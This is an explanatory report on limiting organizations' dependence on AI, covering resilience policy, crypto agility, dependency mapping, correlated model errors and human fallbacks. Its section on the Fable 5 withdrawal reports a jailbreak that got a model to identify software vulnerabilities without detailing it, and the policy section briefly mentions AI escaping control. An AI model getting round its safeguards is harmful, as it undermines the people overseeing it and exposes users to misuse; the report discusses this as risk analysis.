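For the insurer, the analysts might vary how often each failure occurs, how long it lasts and how many trained staff are available, and might find that the fallback does badly mainly when silent errors go unnoticed for more than a month. A weekly check of 50 random claims might fix most of that for much less money than the filter. If it didn't, managers would only have to judge whether errors that long were likely enough to worry about, which is easier than putting a probability on every future. The 48% threshold is a small example of the same reasoning.

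The method still can't test a plan against a future that the model can't represent. If nobody programs in the possibility that an attacker hijacks the agent and the filter together, no simulation will include it.

### The case from "normal technology"

Probabilities are especially contentious when people disagree about what AI will become. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Others expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor think evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute soon, and that policies against one danger can worsen the other. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence,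 but it would also concentrate the market, so one flaw could affect every product built on the same model.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have policymakers prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They reject the usual method of weighting each outcome by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. AI catastrophe, they argue, has neither a comparable set of past events nor a precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

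Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, a term they borrow from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who count it among four ways to govern a new technology, along with risk analysis, precaution and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor use it for steps taken before harm occurs that limit the damage when it does. Wildavsky separates resilience from anticipation more sharply, but their definition is better suited to reducing exposure. A cap on the number of users has to be in place before a failure, as with anticipation, but nobody has to predict which failure it will be.

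Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects the general foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labor markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more. The third includes early warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory reports of harmful incidents. They call these three groups "no regret" policies because they should help whatever AI becomes. The fourth promotes competition and wide access to AI, partly through openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that policies in this last group could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course.

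"No regret" has a looser meaning here than in the insurer's table, where it would mean that no other choice could have done better in any column. An early warning system that never detects anything still costs money that a government could have spent on hospitals. The third group also includes defenses against already identified AI risks, and those defenses are as specific to a hazard as the insurer's filter.

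The main objection to the essay concerns speed. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will invalidate any calculation based on what AI cannot do. It also disputes that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning them. If the forecasters are right, a government that waits to change course may have too little time. That especially weakens the case for openly released models, which nobody can recall once thousands of people have downloaded them. It weakens the case for whistleblower protection much less, because such protection would be useful whether or not they are right.

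The journalist Derek Thompson accepts more of the essay. In 2026 he praised it and noted that US growth and employment still looked ordinary three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, but he asked what would follow if the essay were wrong. He argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because new abilities emerge unexpectedly, which could justify extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) responds by arguing for building resilience through ordinary policy instead, and considers why governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

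Both sides of that exchange accept that nobody can foresee the danger. One side favors resilience because a rule aimed at a particular danger may miss the one that arrives, while the other would hold models back because that danger may be too large to recover from. They disagree about whether society could survive the first serious failure. They can't settle this with a regret table, because someone has to decide how large a loss to enter for the worst case.

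*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) calls the view of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong, yet allows that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. Others support resilience for practical reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats it as part of a competitive national strategy. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, propose a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where they find that companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. *Radical Optionality* assumes that nobody yet knows how best to govern transformative AI and proposes keeping options open until someone does. A policy supported for such different reasons is less likely to depend on any one forecast. Its supporters may still disagree on what to fund, though,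 because "resilience" can describe both a spare power supply and a free press.

Narayanan and Kapoor now give more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organizational bottlenecks that slow its effects. In their account, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics attend only to the potential, while defenders of existing institutions attend only to the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously. They favor a broad set of defenses that includes alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor still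 support resilience after changing their emphasis on the speed of AI, which is consistent with its purpose as a policy meant to hold up under different assumptions.

### Replaceable cryptography

In late 2026, organizations around the world had to respond to a danger involving cryptography without being allowed to know its details. Cryptography uses mathematical methods, or algorithms, to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Most of the internet relies on a small number of these algorithms. Engineers were already replacing some of them with post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand attacks from future quantum computers.

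On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but on the same day the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

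A senior British official told reporters the next day that the discovery was new and valid, but would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and declined to publish their methods.

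A bank therefore knew that some algorithm was flawed, but not which one or how badly. It could still act on much of the official advice. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the steps, which include making an inventory of the algorithms in use, which doesn't require knowing which one is weak, and identifying equipment that nobody can update. Otto adds that the NSA put as much weight on how easily an algorithm can be replaced as on how strong it is.

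Engineers call this ability to replace algorithms crypto agility. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines it as the capabilities needed to swap algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping operations running. The paper came out a year before the warning and recommended agility because algorithms have needed replacing many times and will again. The later discoveries mainly changed how urgent that advice was.

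Past replacements were slow. Barker and colleagues describe how organizations kept using a stopgap called Triple DES until NIST disallowed it in 2024, 23 years after its successor was ready. Researchers found a weakness in another algorithm, SHA-1, in 2005, and NIST's deadline for abandoning it completely is the end of 2030. One reason for such delays is that many devices have their cryptographic key size fixed at manufacture, so changing it means buying a new device. Barker and colleagues judge that designing a long-lived device to allow such changes is generally cheaper than replacing it.

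Agility makes software more complicated because it has to support several algorithms, and an attacker may be able to trick two computers into agreeing on the weakest one they share. Some post-quantum algorithms also need more bandwidth. A signature under one of the new standards is 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an older RSA signature of roughly the same strength against ordinary computers. Switching algorithms also can't protect messages that spies have already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

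Agility also requires something to switch to. The two main post-quantum standards in the United States both rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the alternative for exchanging keys without them is unfinished. Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated results on lattices. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that one paper describes a new quantum attack on the standards and three support the security of lattice systems. The attack is far from practical, but an organization that moves everything to lattices and makes them hard to replace may be stuck if mathematicians find another weakness, even though it has protected itself against the one it was warned about. Moving to a particular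 algorithm is therefore closer to the insurer's filter, and keeping the ability to move again is closer to the fallback.

The case is weaker evidence for acting without a forecast than it first appears. Bank managers didn't know the details, but the officials advising them did, and asked for speed because of them. This knowledge also affected budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish converting their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Before the discoveries, an organization had good reason to prefer replaceable algorithms, but little basis for deciding how much to spend on them or how soon. It is also too early to know whether organizations that had prepared will switch faster than the rest.

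### A test for a general safeguard

People who sell or propose a safeguard can easily claim that it helps against anything. An operator can check the claim with four questions:

1. Does the safeguard reduce the loss, after its own cost, in at least three failures of different kinds: one that stops the service, one that makes it wrong and one in which someone turns it against its owner?
2. Does it make any other failure more likely or more damaging?
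3. Would it still work if the AI system, its provider and anything else they share were all unavailable or untrustworthy?
4. How likely must a failure be for the safeguard to pay for itself, and would a colleague who doubts the danger accept that figure?

The insurer's filter fails the first question because it makes an outage and a hijacking slightly more expensive. The fallback passes the first question but may fail the last because of the 35% threshold. An up-to-date inventory of where an organization uses AI does well on most of the questions. It shows which services an outage will stop, which decisions to recheck after silent errors and which accounts to lock after a hijacking. Maintaining it might take one employee a few weeks a year. The operator should keep a paper copy in case the system storing the inventory fails, and should guard it because it would also help an attacker.

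## How can critical dependence on AI be found and limited?

An inventory of AI systems is of little use if it leaves out the ones nobody remembers choosing. A hospital may have records on its triage tool but know nothing about the language model in its dictation software. If losing that model would stop an essential service, the hospital has a critical dependency that its inventory misses.

### Tracing the components

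The search for critical dependence starts with the services that have to continue, because a list of AI products doesn't show what each product supports. British banks already list these services to set their impact tolerances. For each service, staff can follow one ordinary case, such as a payment, from start to finish and note every system that handles it. They can then find out which of those systems use AI, who supplies the model and whose computers it runs on.

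Shelby divides the AI components a service depends on into models the firm developed itself, models inside products it bought, and external models it uses over the internet. Firms often miss some of them because a vendor builds AI into a product, or a project team connects a model to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the firm's AI register. One department checks models for accuracy and fairness while another plans for outages, and the two rarely share their records, so a model can pass every fairness check before anyone has asked what would happen without it.

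A firm can find some of the missing models in its invoices and network logs, because it pays for outside models and its computers send them data. Calls that a software vendor makes from its own servers don't appear in those records. The hospital therefore has to ask the dictation company which model it uses, where the model runs and how much notice customers get before it changes.

Vendors have their own vendors, so the tracing could continue indefinitely. It is sensible to stop at suppliers whose failure would take longer to disrupt the service than the hospital would need to find a replacement. Doctors would notice within minutes if the company that hosts the dictation model went offline, but they might notice nothing for a year if the factory that makes the host's chips closed.

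### Shelby's matrix

Once the components are mapped, Shelby rates each one on two scales. Criticality is how much the component contributes to an important service, and so how badly its failure would disrupt that service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could keep delivering the service without the component. It has three levels. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work, within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if the service stops when the component does. Together, the two ratings place the component in one of four tiers.

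| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, seek assurances from the provider, plan an exit and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the alternative regularly and decide how much disruption is tolerable while using it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain the component and watch for critical services starting to rely on it |
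| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

One of Shelby's examples is transaction monitoring, in which a bank screens payments for signs of crime. Suppose the bank replaced its fixed screening rules, such as flagging any large transfer to a new account, with a machine learning model. Payments are an important service and need the screening, so criticality is high. Substitutability depends on whether the bank can still use the old rules. If it shut them down and has no other method, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. In an outage, the bank would have to stop payments or let them through unchecked. Even without an outage, the model could drift and pass suspicious payments or block legitimate ones.

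If the bank keeps the rules running and up to date, the same model belongs in Tier 2. Criminals change their methods, so someone has to keep revising the rules, even though the bank hopes never to use them. An executive who sees only the new model's accuracy would probably cut that expense as a routine saving, which would move the bank into Tier 1.

Shelby's other examples show why a firm should repeat the exercise for each supplier. A chatbot that answers customers is in Tier 2 as long as contact center staff could take over its work. The firm may also use the chatbot's provider for internal tools and for checking new customers' documents. Each use may be non-critical on its own, but the firm would lose them all at once if the provider failed. Sorting the register by supplier shows which uses depend on the same provider.

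The ratings depend on judgment, as Shelby acknowledges in proposing a numerical score as future work. Firms could start by comparing how long a service can be down with how long it would take to change models. If the triage service can be down for only 12 hours and changing models takes three weeks, the model isn't substitutable in practice. Tier 2 also combines two protections against different hazards. A second AI model helps if the first supplier goes bankrupt, but only a method without AI helps if a court forbids the hospital from using AI for triage.

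### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its most capable models the same day. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems.

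Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive described the finding to the Treasury secretary on June 11. At 1 p.m. the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Axios, 2026). Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export control order. Export controls restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreigners, and this order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

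Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips and other hardware.

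The shutdown applied to every customer, American or foreign. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure is the number of people who had access to the model, and how many depended on it can't be inferred from it. Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reported alarm among European and Canadian leaders that American rules could cut off projects in their countries.

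Most customers could switch to another model, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, as did its competitors' models. Anthropic gave no figures on which models customers used instead, so outsiders can't tell how well they managed. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which suggests that the substitutes were good enough for some security work. Users of Mythos 5 were worse off, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

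The models' newness probably limited the harm more than anything customers did. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies could have rebuilt an important service around it or dismantled what they used before. If the order had come a year later, some customers would have had software tuned to the model and no staff who remembered the old process. An absence of more than 18 days would have been far too long for a service like the triage tool, which had 12 hours to spare.

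On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that customers who bought it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer. A customer with contracts at all three clouds would still have lost access to the model, because those contracts would only have protected against the failure of a cloud.

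Customers also had to adjust to a new filter in Fable 5. The filter blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter flags harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its software with Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again in July.

Reliability testing checks for wrong answers and downtime, so it would have missed this hazard, because Fable 5 was working. Anthropic, government bodies and outside firms had also spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Customers would have lost the model whether or not the order was justified, which people still dispute. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and an outside security expert who read Amazon's report thought the response was disproportionate,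 while a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness".

The scope of an order determines which substitutes remain available. In February, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from all of the company's products. An older Anthropic model would have been useless to a defense contractor then, although it would have been a good substitute in June. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Such a rule could remove several companies' best models at once, leaving only weaker ones. Customers can prepare by checking that their service still works, perhaps more slowly, on a less capable model.

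Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, suggests that AI developers and customers consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A provider that could reliably check nationality might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off every user. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". One such shutdown is not enough to estimate how often customers should expect another.

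### Ten services on one model

Suppose a city has ten services that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they use ten separate models that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they all use one model and fail together when it fails, the chance is 1%.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
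|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one service fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least three fail | about 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | effectively zero | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns. Sharing a model makes a year without any failure more likely, so a city that judges the arrangement by typical years will be pleased with it. The difference between the columns matters when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. A city with enough spare staff to run two services by hand gets into trouble only when three or more fail, which is nearly 90 times more likely with the shared model. The table understates the contrast, because independent failures in the same year would seldom happen on the same day.

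Real suppliers lie somewhere between the two columns. Nuclear engineers study common-cause failures, in which several components fail together because of something they share. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) attributes these failures to a cause and a coupling factor that lets the cause affect several components. In AI, the cause might be a fire at a data center, and the coupling factor might be that two model providers rent computers there.

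A standard measure of coupling is the beta factor, β, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines as the share of a component's failures that come from events that hit the whole group. If each of two suppliers fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared event, and the second is the chance that both suppliers fail for separate reasons. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the calculation is:

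0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

The chance that both suppliers fail together is about 0.11% a year, eleven times the 0.01% (1% × 1%) it would be if they were independent. A second supplier still helps a lot, because with only one the chance of losing the service is 1%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two suppliers fail | All of three suppliers fail |
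|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

At a β of 10%, adding a third supplier barely reduces the joint risk. Halving β to 5% would reduce it much more, to about 0.06%. A city with two suppliers should therefore look for what they share, such as a cloud host, a login system or a government that could restrict both, before it signs a third contract. The 10% is only an assumption, and the right figure for two AI companies would depend on the hazard. Engineers who lack failure records sometimes estimate β by scoring how similar the components are, and an operator could do the same for its suppliers.

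### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models can also fail together while both are running, by giving the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13%.

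Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. The measure may partly reflect how tempting some wrong answers are, because a good model that misses a hard question is likely to choose the option closest to the truth. Kim and colleagues mention this limitation.

Later tests also found that different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. On one test, leading models from different providers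 had an error correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together, compared with 0.40 for models within Google's Gemini family. Choosing another provider did not lower the correlation on that test, but pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lowered it to 0.07.

Even a lower correlation may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models whether claims were true and looked at how often both accepted a false one. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is:

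p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models from the same family each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, their joint error, the share of false claims that both accept, is about 4.2%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the joint error to 3.3%. But if the new model accepts 15% of false claims, the joint error is 4.3%, slightly worse than the original pair. Both correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using one method of reading answers from the models' internal states. In their data, switching families lowered the joint error from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

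Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), about twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17 problems.

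Some of the evidence that AI models share errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But any two sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens, so high correlations don't by themselves show that the models share a flaw. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether models' errors cluster by topic, as they would if the models lacked the same knowledge. The largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came from one small model. Multiple-choice tests can produce such patterns, but they can also hide shared failures, because some models guess correctly. When Chen asked a set of graduate-level science questions without answer options,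 all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them.

The triage service can't estimate its own risk from any of these benchmarks, but it could run two models on several hundred past cases with known outcomes and count the patients both would have wrongly sent home. A low count would justify using one model to check the other. Even if the count were high, the second model could still take over if the first supplier had an outage.

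### Monoculture without a shock

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from agriculture, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single variety of crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, both firms do best to choose the algorithm, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

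An invented example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 0 to an employer. A correct ranking puts them in that order, while a mistaken one puts the 6 first, the 0 second and the 10 last. Each firm's own ranking is mistaken 20% of the time, and the algorithm's is mistaken 6% of the time.

The worthless candidate gets a job only if both rankings are mistaken. The first firm then takes the 6 and the second takes the 0, for a total of 6 instead of 16. This happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) when the firms judge separately, and 6% of the time when they share the algorithm, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. The firms' average total is 15.6 without the algorithm and 15.4 with it. Still, neither firm wants to give up the algorithm, as the average value of one firm's hire shows.

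| | Firm uses its own judgment | Firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rival uses its own judgment | 7.80 | 8.22 |
| Rival uses the algorithm | 7.66 | 7.70 |

The loss in the example is small, and later theory suggests this may be typical of hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and found that firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy made up for it.

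Averages can hide how many people every firm rejects. In another of the simulations, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a different language model, about 20% got none, and if all used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable. In health care, a patient who doubts one hospital's advice could go to another for a second opinion and get the same mistake from the same model.

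### Lock-in

A firm that has found a dependency may still be unable to end it. Staff write instructions that work best with one model, build software around features that only its provider offers, and retrain the model on the firm's data. Each step makes the model more useful but also more expensive to replace, a problem economists call lock-in.

Lock-in could matter for American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, because the US government might restrict those models. In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees opened an investigation into the growing use of models from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They began by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland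 Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The investigation covered the national security, cybersecurity and economic risks of building such models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive data.

An open-weight model becomes harder to remove when a company retrains it on its own data or builds it deep into its products. Good records of where the company uses the model would make removal faster. A supplier cannot switch off a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own computers, so the company avoids the problem that Fable 5's customers had. But a government can order the company to stop using the model, so it still needs a plan for removing it, even if it chose open weights because nobody can take them away.

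Shelby's main remedy is an abstraction layer, which is software that sits between a firm's applications and the models they use. The applications send every request to this layer in one format, and the layer translates it for whichever model the firm has chosen. The firm can then change models without rewriting each application. The firm also has to avoid features that only one provider offers, at least where it may need to switch. To test the arrangement, staff would move one service to a second model on a quiet day and record how long it takes to get acceptable results.

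### What a second supplier costs

The second supplier's model may be worse. If a firm splits its work evenly between a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time, it makes 50% more mistakes than it would using only the better one. Using both models on every case doesn't reliably solve this, since Chen found that combinations rarely beat the best single model. A firm can avoid most of the loss by keeping the weaker model in reserve, but it must then test that model often enough to know that it still works.

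Using more suppliers also requires more code, which can fail. Suppose the abstraction layer has a 0.2% chance of failing each year. Two suppliers with a β of 10% fail together in about 0.11% of years, so the layer is the more likely cause of a total loss. The overall risk is about 0.31%, which is well below the 1% for a single supplier but nearly three times what the firm would calculate if it left out the layer.

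Using a second supplier increases the risk of data theft, because a thief can steal records by breaking into either supplier, whereas the service stops only when both fail. If each supplier has a 1% yearly chance of a breach and β is 10%, the chance of at least one breach is about 1.9%, nearly double that of a single supplier. A hospital can reduce this risk by sending no patient records to the reserve supplier until it needs the model, and by testing the connection with invented cases.

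Some firms could limit shared dependence without paying for two models for every service. The city with ten services could run five on one supplier's model and five on another's. At a β of 10%, the chance of losing all ten in a year falls from 1% to 0.11%, the same as if every service had both models. The average number of failures stays at 0.1 because no service has a reserve. The chance of losing at least five services rises to 1.9%, so the split makes sense if the city has enough staff to run five services by hand but not ten.

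## What makes a fallback work when the AI is gone?

A city that plans to run five services by hand needs people who still know how to do the work. Operators can also fall back on another model, a simpler program or a smaller service. The reason the AI is gone determines which of these remain usable.

### Four kinds of fallback

A second AI model can often take over at close to full speed. A rule-based program is cruder because it follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "send anyone with chest pain to hospital". Human staff can handle cases that no rule covers, but they work slowly. An operator can also reduce the service, for example by answering only urgent calls and asking everyone else to wait a day.

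| Fallback | The AI provider has an outage | The AI gives wrong answers | A government forbids the use of AI | Hackers take down the operator's own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Works if it runs on other computers | May repeat the mistakes | Fails | Usually fails |
| Rule-based program | Works | Works for cases the rules cover | Usually works | Works only on separate equipment |
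| Human staff | Work if there are enough of them | Work once somebody notices | Work | Work if they have phones and paper records |
| Reduced service | Works | Limits how many people get wrong answers | Works | Works if people can still reach it |

People are the most versatile fallback in the table, but a pandemic or a strike could make them unavailable while the computers kept running. A good plan usually combines several kinds of fallback. In the triage service, a phone menu with a few fixed questions could pick out the urgent patients, nurses could advise them, and the others could wait.

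### Why a second system may fail with the first

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. They assumed that teams who never spoke would make different mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random test cases.

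Each program was right on more than 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. The students hadn't copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made equivalent mistakes on those parts.

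A second program still added protection. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on about 0.4, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overstated the protection more than thirtyfold. Two AI models may share much more than two students did, including training data, and the tests of correlated errors described earlier give little reason to expect their failures to be less correlated.

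A fallback that works by a different method from the AI is less likely to share its weak points. The way a patient describes chest pain might confuse two language models alike, but a fixed rule about chest pain doesn't depend on the wording. If the rule, the models and a nurse all follow the same outdated medical guideline, though, they will all be wrong.

### Staffed, competent and practiced

Many organizations name human oversight as their fallback for AI failure. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A human fallback needs staff who practice often enough to stay able to do the work without the AI. If the firm has shut down the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and counts the AI as irreplaceable, whatever is in the firm's records.

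A hospital can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. It might have excellent triage nurses, but only 20 of them. It might have 80 nurses, half of whom joined after the tool arrived and have never assessed a patient without it. Or it might have enough experienced nurses, but they last worked without the tool three years ago and no longer know where the paper forms are.

Staff also need information and authority. If patients' histories are stored in the AI vendor's system, nurses lose access to them when that system goes down. If only the medical director may switch the tool off, a night supervisor who sees it giving dangerous advice has to wait until the director can be reached.

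Shelby argues from reasoning and stylized examples, and doesn't count how many real fallbacks turn out to be fictional. A firm can test its own fallback by running the service without the AI. Talking through the plan in a managers' meeting would reveal an out-of-date phone list, but not how many patients a nurse can advise in a shift. The hospital has to switch the tool off on a quiet morning and count how many patients each nurse advises.

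### When the AI fails without stopping

A fallback is useless if nobody starts it, which can easily happen when an AI gets worse without stopping, as the credit-scoring model did. Shelby calls this silent degradation. Engineers of large computer networks describe a similar problem, gray failure, in which a component has partly failed.

An organization can set a tolerance for wrong output, as well as for downtime, so staff know when to switch to the fallback. Shelby would treat the service as down once the AI's error rate exceeds that tolerance. The triage service might accept the tool sending 2% of patients to the wrong place, since nurses make mistakes too, but switch to the fallback at 5%.

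Staff can apply such a limit only if they can measure errors. One method is to regularly run the model on a canary set, a collection of cases with known answers. Suppose the triage service runs 200 old cases through the tool every morning. At the normal error rate of 2%, staff expect four mistakes. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so one extra mistake means little, and managers set the alarm at ten.

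| True error rate | Expected mistakes in 200 cases | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 4 | 0.7% |
| 3% | 6 | 8% |
| 6% | 12 | 77% |

At the normal error rate, the service gets about three false alarms a year. A jump to 6% usually sets off the alarm on the first morning. A rise to 3% takes about 12 days on average to detect, and if the tool answers 8,000 patients a day, it gives roughly 1,000 extra wrong answers in that time. The service would detect the small rise sooner with a larger canary set.

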